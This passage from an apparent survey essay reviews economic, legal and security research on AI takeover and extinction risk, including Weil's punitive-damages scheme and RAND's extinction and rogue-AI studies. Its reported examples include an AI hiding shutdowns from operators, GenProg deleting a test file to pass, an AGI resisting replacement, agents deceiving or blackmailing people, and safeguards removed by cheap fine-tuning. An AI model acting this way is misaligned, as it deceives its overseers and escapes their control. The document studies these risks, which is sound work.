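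Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity as a whole. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow by 30%, but there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. If W₀ is total welfare without a takeover and Wₐ is total welfare in cornucopia, the planner should take the gamble only when (1 − p)Wₐ is greater than W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

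p = 1 − W₀/Wₐ

Growiec and Prettner believe that AI under human control would also speed up growth, but they assume only the historical growth rate for the safe option. This assumption favors AI, because a higher rate would raise W₀ and lower the acceptable risk.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure welfare from consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

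where θ stands for aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), so with their preferred value of 1.5 no amount of wealth can raise it above 2.

With that value and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, she accepts it only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, she never takes the gamble.

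Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk, setting θ to 1, which gives lower figures than their preferred value would. She would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. She would give up about a quarter to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. They contrast this with the roughly $50 million the world spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

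The 87.5% of consumption would be paid from the takeover onwards, out of an economy growing by 30% a year. Losing that share would return consumption to its level about seven years earlier, which is much less painful than losing it today. The payment also buys complete safety, which no research programme can promise. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what safety would be worth and shouldn't be read as a budget for next year. But a society that would pay this much for complete safety should also pay a fair amount for a small reduction in risk, so there is still a case for spending far more than $50 million.

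### Were the referees right?

Growiec names only one of the seven journals that refused the paper without review, *Futures*, which told him that the topic was outside its scope. That is an ordinary reason for a desk rejection, but it is strange here because *Futures* publishes interdisciplinary work on the future.

We have only the excerpts Growiec chose from the two reviews that followed, and he was angry when he chose them. He is also an interested party, since he calls himself a "doomer" and supports a pause in the race to AGI. But the objections he quotes are specific enough to judge.

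Both referees complained about missing evidence, and one called the probabilities highly subjective. This is a weak objection by the normal standards of economic theory. Theorists often take a quantity that nobody can measure and work out how large it must be to change a decision, and the 0.28% threshold is an example. Acemoglu and Lensman built their starting belief by doubling a figure from a survey of experts, and a leading journal published the result. The complaint is fairer for a table in which Growiec and Prettner match invented values of p₁ to p₄ to the public estimates of well-known people. They warn readers not to attribute the values to those people, but the table adds little except an appearance of precision.

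One referee also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction) too abstract, with no practical way to implement them. Growiec replied that no such way exists because nobody has solved alignment yet. He is right that a theory paper doesn't have to supply the engineering. But the authors recommend spending on alignment research, and their model can't be used to estimate what that spending would achieve, because it doesn't link the amount spent to the risk.

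Another objection in the reviews was that assuming a takeover is irreversible is too absolute. Growiec answered with a joke about film heroes who defeat the machines, but the objection seems to be the best of the three. Economists usually relax such an assumption and show how the results change. Here the conclusion would hardly change. If people had a 50% chance of regaining control from a misaligned AI and returning to ordinary growth, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.56% instead of 0.28%.

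The paper's most questionable number may be its starting level of consumption, which none of the objections Growiec quotes addresses. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive. Their published thresholds imply that today's level, where they start, is about 47,000 times that minimum. That looks like typical yearly consumption in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar. When θ is 1.5, this starting level puts today's welfare at 1.99 out of a possible 2, so the planner refuses to risk everyone's life for an improvement of about half a percent.

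Suppose instead that people need $1,000 a year to survive, so that today's level is 47 times the minimum. Putting this into the same equations gives very different limits:

| Aversion to risk (θ) | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a minimum of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

A limit of 9% falls within the range of existing estimates. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the heads of several leading AI companies have mentioned 10% to 25%. These are estimates of the overall risk, not the risk after a takeover, but the planner's decision would depend on which estimate she believed.

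The result on spending changes much less. With the higher minimum and θ at 1, the planner would still give up 75% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk, down from 87.5%. So the claim that society should spend much more on safety doesn't depend on the starting level, unlike the claim that it should refuse almost any risk.

### The paper's eventual publication

The paper came out in 2026 in *Economic Modelling*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to Growiec's list of publications. In the revised version, from April 2026, he and Prettner thank two anonymous reviewers and the editor. The rejections delayed the paper and probably kept it out of a more prominent journal.

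Growiec had already written about the subject in *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), published in a Lithuanian economics journal. He wrote that transformative AI would probably arrive within one to four decades and posed an "imminent existential risk". He also discussed whether work on such risks is fair to poor people alive today, and how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The second question is close to the referees' main complaint about the later paper.

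Seven desk rejections are hard to interpret without a comparison. Leading economics journals turn down most of what they receive, often without review, and we don't know how ambitious the two authors were in choosing journals. A fair test would compare their paper with others of similar quality, on AI and wages or AI and fraud, submitted to the same journals. One researcher who replied to Growiec's complaint had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish on how to survive a nuclear winter. If that experience is typical, work on extreme catastrophes in general may be hard to publish.

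Growiec has offered several explanations for the rejections. He thinks journals prefer empirical studies, which in AI are out of date by the time they appear, and that the thought of extinction frightens editors. He has also written that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups, while small changes to established models are much easier to publish. The last explanation seems the most plausible. A preference for data can't fully explain the rejections, because Acemoglu and Lensman's paper was also pure theory. There is no evidence about what frightens editors.

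### Charles Jones's two papers

The strongest evidence that journals have no general ban on the topic is the work of Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. His article "The A.I. Dilemma" weighs faster growth against the risk that AI causes human extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024, the same year it published Acemoglu and Lensman's model of misuse.

Jones treats the development of AI as a single gamble, whereas Growiec and Prettner also allow for later disasters. They report that he too found that the decision depends on whether welfare has an upper limit. If it does, extra consumption soon becomes nearly worthless compared with staying alive. He also considered that AI might cure diseases, which makes the gamble more attractive. This benefit matters even to rich people, because someone who has little use for a second car may still want another 20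 years of life.

In a 2025 working paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk. The economist and Labor politician Andrew Leigh described Jones's answer in a University of Tasmania lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, a standard tool for decisions such as whether a safer road is worth its cost. If people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they implicitly value a life at 1,000 times that, or $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head even in the United States.

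How much a society should spend also depends on how far the spending lowers the risk. Leigh reports that some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and the main version more than 8%. These figures give no weight to future generations, so they avoid the ethicists' objection that worry about extinction depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Jones compares them with the roughly 4% of GDP that it made sense to spend on limiting deaths from COVID-19.

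Jones's 8% is an estimate of how much is worth spending, while Growiec and Prettner's 87.5% is an estimate of the most that people would give up, out of a much richer future, for complete safety. Both figures are far larger than what the world spends now.

Jones's success shows that a leading economics journal would publish a model in which AI kills everyone, but not that journals treat all economists alike. Growiec has pointed out that Jones has an outstanding reputation, and an editor may trust a famous economist with a strange topic more readily than two less famous ones.

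### Two accounts of economists' habits

Leigh, a former economics professor, thinks his colleagues neglect extinction because their tools suit small changes, risks that somebody can price, and outcomes within a familiar range. The main problem, in his view, is that "most of economics is about recoverable mistakes." A country can recover from a recession or a war, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction.

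He makes the difference precise by including an extra term in the usual sum of welfare over time, equal to 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption for some years without changing this term, whereas extinction sets it to 0 permanently and so removes all the welfare that would have followed.

This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model quite well. The model allows for permanent damage, because some sectors can never give up the harmful technology, but society always survives.

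Leigh's lecture is also evidence that the habit isn't very hard to break. He gets from ordinary economics to extinction in a few steps, using familiar ideas about public goods and companies that ignore the harm they do to others. A company keeps most of the profit from a more capable AI system, while the benefits of a safer one go largely to its rivals and to people not yet born, so markets produce too little safety. He analyses both misaligned AI and engineered pandemics this way. If the tools work this well, they can explain what economists tend to notice first, but not why economists would be unable to write about loss of control.

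The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a harsher diagnosis in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. He argues that textbook concepts that work well for most subjects mislead people about AGI, starting with "labor" and "capital". In a textbook, capital means things like machines and buildings, which usually make workers more productive. Companies could manufacture AGI, like capital, but it could also do everything a worker does, including starting companies and inventing things. An economist who classifies AGI as capital may conclude that it will raise wages, and one who thinks of it as a tool is unlikely to ask what it would do if nobody were in charge.

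Growiec agrees with Byrnes, and has written that most economists he talks to tacitly assume AI will always be a tool in people's hands. His own models replace labor and capital with hardware, which covers all physical work by people or machines, and software, which covers all thinking by either. As long as people must do some of the thinking, they limit how fast the economy can grow. Once computers can do all of it, growth depends on how fast companies can build computers and robots, and the question of who makes the decisions arises naturally. Growiec says reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups like this one.

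Some readers of Byrnes's essay defended the economists. One accepted that many economists miss the point about AI, but thought the real disagreement was about whether superintelligence is plausible in the next decade or so. The reader wrote that doubting this is the mainstream view "basically everywhere in academia", and that economists' distrust of grand claims usually makes them more accurate. Another thought that economic principles were sound and that the two sides differed only in the capabilities they expected AGI to have.

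Byrnes conceded that economists are no worse than other groups, and that soldiers, for instance, tend to see AGI as just another weapon. But he didn't accept that the dispute was about the next ten years. He pointed out that people worry about what climate change will do in 2050 or 2100, so someone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would hardly ignore it.

The defenders are probably right that doubt explains much of the silence about loss of control, but it doesn't explain as well what economists write about instead. A skeptical economist and a skeptical soldier may be equally doubtful about superintelligence, but the economist will write about jobs and the soldier about weapons, and that difference seems to come from their training. Doubt also doesn't explain why some economists, such as the signatories of the July 2026 statement, expect AI to transform the economy and still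 name unemployment as the main danger.

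## Law review articles that treat loss of control as a legal problem

Growiec had trouble finding a journal for a paper on AI takeover, but legal scholars have placed articles on the same kind of danger in ordinary American law reviews. Five of these, published or accepted since 2024, analyse misaligned AI as a problem the law should address, so all five get the grade *developed*. Some of their proposals would be useful even if AI systems always did what people told them, but others would be pointless.

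### Rules that would also help against misuse

Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) takes its title from Nassim Taleb, who used "black swan" for an extreme event that people fail to predict but can easily explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include the 2008 recession and COVID-19. He argues that regulators had concentrated on AI's immediate harms, such as biased lending, and neglected possible AI failures on the scale of those events.

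Kolt explains misalignment with the example of an AI system that has to save energy at water treatment plants. It might cut off their power, because nobody specified that the plants should keep running. Or it might learn to shut them down only when the operators won't notice. He compares this to what lawyers call a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another person has different interests and is expensive to supervise.

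His threat model includes misalignment, cyberattacks, fraud and damage to political institutions. He wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, try several unrelated strategies, prefer those that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting, and give more weight to worst cases. All of this advice would also apply if the only danger were misuse by terrorists.

*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) begins with misuse. It describes an experiment at MIT in which researchers asked a Meta language model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training to remove its safeguards, after which it gave step-by-step advice. The article then covers bias, fraud, privacy, unemployment and weapons before alignment, which has a full part to itself.

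That part relies on comparisons with contracts. A homeowner who asks a painter to paint the house white doesn't want the windows or the cat painted, but no contract can list every such exception. Software can also follow an instruction in a way nobody intended. When researchers asked a program called GenProg to make another program's output match a test file, it deleted the file.

Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate the development and training of AI as well as particular uses. Misuse alone would justify much of this, since a safeguard that costs $200 to remove is hard to fix after release. Their special concern about systems that improve themselves depends more on misalignment. They don't think a large-scale AI calamity is likely, and think extinction is even less likely, but they argue for precaution because the harm could be irreversible. The warnings they cite include the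 article by Federspiel and colleagues, so the doctors' concern about AGI reached at least one other profession.

### How to deter a disaster that leaves nobody to sue

Gabriel Weil of Touro University starts from tort law, the rules under which people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. His paper first circulated as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

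The basic idea is that a company will take the right amount of care if it has to pay for all the harm it causes. Weil likes this approach because nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe, and liability gives companies a reason to find out. But current law mostly requires victims to prove negligence. As he explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), they would have to identify a reasonable precaution the company failed to take, and deciding not to build the system doesn't count as one.

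He would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that the law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers this way.

Strict liability still fails for the worst harms, because nobody can sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might leave no working courts. Even if the courts survived, a company that had killed a million people would owe far more than it owned. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs it nothing more. Weil said in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk*, that insurance policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion. That would cover roughly a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use.

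He would collect the money earlier, by having courts add punitive damages to victims' compensation after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Suppose an AI agent running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company would compensate these patients and also pay for the risk of catastrophe it took by deploying the agent. The Hugging Face break-in, over which California has sued OpenAI, is roughly this kind of near miss.

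Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim would receive:

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

N is the expected harm (probability times size) from catastrophes too large to compensate. Cₚ is this victim's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the total the company should expect to pay all victims. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Eₐ is the average of that measure across all injuries.

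### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $20 billion deploys the clinical trial agent. There is a 50% chance that the agent injures patients, who would be owed $40 million in total, so Cₜ is $20 million. There is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so N is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its owners' expected loss from the same risk is only $2 million.

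The company could buy a safety measure for $100 million that would halve both risks.

| Expected cost to the company | Compensation only | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for injured patients | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss of the company in a disaster | $2 million | $2 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $1,000 million |
| Total | $22 million | $1,022 million |
| Saving from the safety measure | $11 million | $511 million |

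The measure is worth about $510 million to society. If the company owed only compensatory damages, the measure would save it $11 million, which is too little for the company to buy the measure. Adding punitive damages would raise the savings enough for the measure to easily pay for itself.

If Eₚ equals Eₐ, a patient with $1 million of injuries would receive one-twentieth of N, or $50 million, in punitive damages. A patient hurt by a misprinted dose would get less, because better proofreading does little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil recognises that a company might otherwise train its system to avoid small, visible accidents without making it any safer, and wants courts to give this adjustment heavy weight.

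The example shows a problem with the formula. If the accident happens, actual compensation is $40 million, so punitive damages come to $2 billion. The accident had a 50% chance of happening, so the company's expected bill is $1 billion, which is the right amount. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate Cₜ from the harm the system has actually done. They would then use $40 million and award $1 billion in total, so the company would expect to pay for only half of the risk it created. To get the incentive right, a court would have to estimate how likely the accident had been before it happened.

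Rare accidents are a bigger problem. If the chance of injuring patients were 1% instead of 50%, the company would need to pay $100 billion after an accident to make its expected bill $1 billion. The company has only $20 billion, so its expected bill can't exceed $200 million. Weil accepts that his scheme wouldn't work very well if companies expected few near misses. A misaligned system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would produce hardly any near misses, so liability is weakest against the kind of system that worried Armitage.

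Very large risks also exceed what companies can pay. Weil gives the example of a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Counting only the eight billion people alive now and valuing each life at $10 million, he puts the expected loss at $80 billion, eight times the largest insurance policy he knew of. He suggests that legislatures require companies to buy insurance before they train or deploy dangerous systems. If no insurer offered an affordable policy, the rule would in effect ban the project. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes covering risks that insurers can't with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

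### Whether courts could do this

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that safety testers could estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system was capable of taking it and, if so, how likely it was to do so. A jury would then decide what a reasonable company should have believed at the time. He expects opposing experts to disagree, but argues that rough awards would be good enough if juries didn't consistently set them too high or too low. That may be optimistic, since jurors who had just heard from injured patients might well err in the same direction.

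The law would also have to change. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. Weil knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route, though he admits that legislatures reforming tort law almost always make suing harder. In nearly every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for the dead person's loss of life. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left, though Weil doubts that judges would apply it that way.

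Other lawyers would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies help pay for each other's catastrophes, giving each a reason to share safety technology with its rivals. This would raise the amount victims could collect, but it still couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction.

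Weil's argument is motivated mainly by misalignment, but his scheme would make sense without it. The formula applies no matter who causes the disaster, and he includes misuse in N. If a chatbot helped a poisoner kill three people, that could count as a near miss for a case in which a chatbot helps someone kill a million. Without misalignment, the case for strict liability would be somewhat weaker, because it rests partly on how hard AI systems are to predict and control.

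### Proposals that need a misaligned system

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call misuse a serious problem and then set it aside. They argue that people and AGI systems would come into conflict under current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose AGI shared 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, and the AGI would have reason to resist. The two sides would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by attacking first, whatever the other did, even though both would prefer peace.

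Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AGI that already expects its owner to shut it down. A simple right to stay switched on wouldn't help either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. They would instead let AGI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AGI might, for instance, supply a cancer cure in return for computing power. The prospect of many such deals would give both sides a reason to avoid conflict, and a court could punish an AGI by taking its property.

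These rights would prevent conflict only if trade with people were worth more to the AGI than whatever it could seize from them. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AGI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do less valuable tasks, to free its own time. This explains why trade could be better for the AGI than no trade, but not why it would be better than conquest, especially if people occupied land and used energy that the AGI wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights wouldn't prevent every conflict.

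The proposal would be pointless if only misuse mattered. An AI system that just followed a fraudster's orders would have no use for its own bank account, although the fraudster might find a use for it.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, is about smaller failures. His main example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, but an equally good one in nearby Indianapolis is much cheaper. Boeglin argues that developers should use the law to train AI systems, because it has developed rules over centuries for how an agent should interpret vague instructions like this. A duty of loyalty would stop ChatGPT from choosing the hotel that paid OpenAI the highest commission. Criminal law would stop it from blackmailing the hotel's owner for a discount, even if the user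 didn't mind.

The same training might have stopped the imagined debt-collection agent that turned to blackmail. But most of Boeglin's proposal would be unnecessary if AI systems already understood their users and served them faithfully. He discusses misalignment in detail but says little about loss of control, noting that the stakes so far have been "decidedly less than existential".

A system can also know the law perfectly and still break it. People obey partly because they fear penalties, and Salib and Goldstein argue that penalties can't deter an AGI with nothing to lose. Boeglin relies on training to make AI systems adopt legal standards as their own, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that training will do this.

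### Why the subject may suit lawyers

Publishing is probably easier in law than in economics. Students edit most American law reviews, and they have less invested in a field's standard models than senior economists do. Legal scholars can also send an article to dozens of law reviews at once, whereas economists are expected to submit to one journal at a time. If each journal had a 5% chance of accepting an unusual paper and decided independently, 50 simultaneous submissions would have a 92% chance of producing at least one acceptance, compared with 34% for eight submissions in a row. Editors' tastes overlap, so the real difference is smaller, but it could still be large.

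Lawyers are also used to arguing from invented cases. A law professor who asks what would happen if an AI agent coerced patients is using a method every law student has seen in class. Growiec's referees, by contrast, complained about missing evidence. The law also sometimes punishes people for harm that didn't happen. Weil notes that attempted murder brings a longer sentence than a beating, even if the victim survives both.

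Perhaps most important, lawyers have old rules for dangerous things that act without human intent. Someone injured by a neighbour's tiger doesn't have to prove what the tiger intended. Acemoglu complained in 2024 that talk of alignment treats AI systems as if they had personalities, but a court could hold a developer liable without deciding whether they do. Corporations are another model, since they can pursue goals that conflict with everyone else's. Arbel and colleagues mention the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded employees for opening accounts and ended up with millions of fake ones.

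Almost every legal scholar has these advantages, but most seem to write about other dangers. Arbel and colleagues found that earlier legal work mainly concerned issues raised by particular uses of AI, such as copyright and accidents with self-driving cars. They named two notable exceptions, one by Kolt. Two years later, Salib and Goldstein wrote that legal scholars had largely called for laws against human misuse. Authors have an incentive to exaggerate a gap they are about to fill. Salib and Goldstein also list Weil's paper among the proposals about misuse, although its main example involves no malicious user.

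The abstract of Geistfeld (2026), *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also discusses strict liability and insurance, but it focuses on compensating accident victims rather than on catastrophe.

### Authors with ties to AI safety

Personal connections may explain more than legal doctrine does. Salib co-directs the Center for Law and AI Risk and advises the Center for AI Safety, which produced the overview that de Lima and colleagues summarised. Goldstein, a philosopher, is also affiliated with the Center for AI Safety.

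Weil's worry about AI came before his legal argument. He told AXRP that he had known about AI risk for over a decade through the rationalist and effective altruist communities, while he worked on climate law. He began working on AI risk professionally during a 2023 fellowship that brought social scientists and philosophers into AI safety. He now sits on the board of Principles of Intelligence and is a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026).

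Kolt and Boeglin co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) with researchers from the Institute for Law & AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Because of these ties, the five articles aren't five independent cases of lawyers discovering the problem, though the ties don't make anyone's arguments wrong. Arbel, Tokson and Lin come closest to being outsiders. They list no posts at AI safety organisations, although they thank Kolt and Salib for comments. Their article is the best evidence here that lawyers will take up misalignment without such a post, but they openly doubt that a catastrophe will happen.

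### Loss of control in statutes and codes

Governments have started to name loss of control in official texts, usually alongside misuse. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit recognised risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration isn't binding, but the preamble to the European Union's AI Act repeats the phrase almost word for word. The EU's 2025 code of practice goes further, listing loss of control as one of four risks that signatories developing the most advanced models should always assess.

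In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned AI systems that copy or spread themselves, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have been more active. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills cover subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, so the total is a poor measure of interest in loss of control.

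California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, explicitly covers loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and developers must tell the state if loss of control over a model kills or injures someone. Salib and Goldstein quote a different clause, on models that help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which makes the act sound like a law about misuse. The act mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and leaves them to work out how to keep control of their models.

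## Security analysts who ask whether AI could cause extinction

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI system could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published their study as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer, a physical scientist, explained their reasoning to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

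The security analysts concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. They had started out as skeptics, so they had expected a less open answer.

### Three routes and four conditions

The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity or ended civilisation didn't count as extinction. The researchers asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try. They also doubted that forecasts of extinction help policymakers.

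Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. That is too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team worried more about disease and judged extinction through an engineered plague plausible. A plague that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, however, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than that, a plague would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off from everyone else.

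Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. An AI system that secretly arranged for factories to make enough of these gases could leave people nowhere to live.

By any of these routes, the AI system would have to do four things:

- adopt the objective of causing extinction
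- gain control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- keep going without people, because some would survive the collapse of society

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four abilities would fail to cause extinction. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

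### What the choice of routes leaves out

The researchers took dangers that people already recognise and asked whether AI could make each one fatal to everyone. Two of the researchers, Lathrop and Moon, had recently worked on RAND's (2024) assessment of global catastrophic risks, which divided up catastrophes in a similar way and assigned different researchers to each hazard. Lathrop worked on AI and Moon on nuclear war.

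Intention looks essential when the analysis starts from weapons. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident", which is surely true of an engineered plague but less obvious for the gases. An AI system that already ran most of the world's factories could release the gases as a by-product, like the pollution that Growiec and Prettner describe. It would not have to intend to kill anyone or hide anything from inspectors, so two of the four conditions would no longer apply.

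The Existential Risk Observatory made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

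The example exaggerates how easy conquest is, because the German army had already spent four days fighting its way into the country. But the general point seems right. The RAND team tested whether an AI system could kill people who were still free to resist it, which is the hardest version of the task.

The Observatory doesn't show that an AI system could take control, and it admits that its scenarios are speculative. One reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that critics should describe a strategy the team had missed. That is a fair request, since nobody can test the claim that AI might use a method no one has thought of. Still, a similar study in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, so a list of known weapons can't set an upper limit on the danger.

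If people gradually handed over control to AI, there might be no weapon or attack for the RAND method to assess. Analysts could still study the danger just as concretely. For instance, they could estimate each year how many weeks people could keep distributing food with the AI systems switched off, and check whether the number was falling.

The strict standard of extinction also makes some very serious dangers look reassuring. According to the Observatory, the full RAND report treats it as a serious risk that AI could start a nuclear war, either by deceiving the people who can order a launch or by breaking into the weapons systems. The only reason the researchers don't call these extinction risks is that they expect some people to survive a nuclear winter.

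### Why the method is still useful

The claim that AI could kill us all is too vague to check. The RAND team turned it into claims about warheads, survivors and factories, which a physicist or an epidemiologist could correct without having an opinion about AI. Growiec and Prettner's invented probabilities are much harder to correct.

One convincing scenario would have refuted the team's hypothesis. The team found two routes that it couldn't rule out, and Vermeer now says it is "not absurd" to think AI could cause extinction. But even if the team had ruled out all three routes, it wouldn't have proved its hypothesis, because there might be a fourth. Its findings of danger are therefore stronger evidence than its findings of safety.

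Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would help against a terrorist as well as a rogue AI system. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

His argument against halting AI development is weaker. He writes that a halt makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. But the decision also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the team chose not to estimate. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who values AI's benefits still refuses to take the risk once it is high enough. The team's study gives little reason to prefer continuing AI development to halting it.

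The article barely earns a grade of *developed* for misalignment. Vermeer analyses what a lethal AI system would need but not how it would come to have a lethal goal. A terrorist could supply the goal, so most of the analysis fits misuse equally well. The Observatory approves of this focus on what AI could do, because a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous whether the bad goals were its own or its owner's.

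At least one news report made the study sound more like a warning about misuse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI could cause great devastation "if it were programmed to do so". This was misleading, because the study's author thought people might build such a system unintentionally.

### RAND's later work on rogue AI

Other RAND researchers soon took loss of control as their starting point. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, called it "increasingly plausible". They cited early signs that AI models can deceive people, protect themselves and copy themselves without help. They found no agreed threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises, and containment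 measures that developers prepare in advance.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed misuse by China, misuse by terrorists, or a rogue, misaligned AI system. Many thought the United States lacked the means to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents were acting on their own.

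Vermeer co-wrote that report and published his own, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a month later. He assumed that a dangerous AI system had spread, or soon would spread, around the world, and considered what the United States could do quickly and without help. He examined three of the "wild options" that, he told Vox, people suggest as if they would work.

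The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Buildings would protect many of the machines inside, and other nuclear powers might well think they were under attack. People could also end up worse off than the AI system if it had shielded robots or backup copies.

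Another option is to shut down the internet. The easiest target may be the central servers that help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. But people need the names more than software does, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet themselves.

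The third option is to release other AI programs to find and delete the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them. People might also be unable to control a program independent enough to defeat the rogue system.

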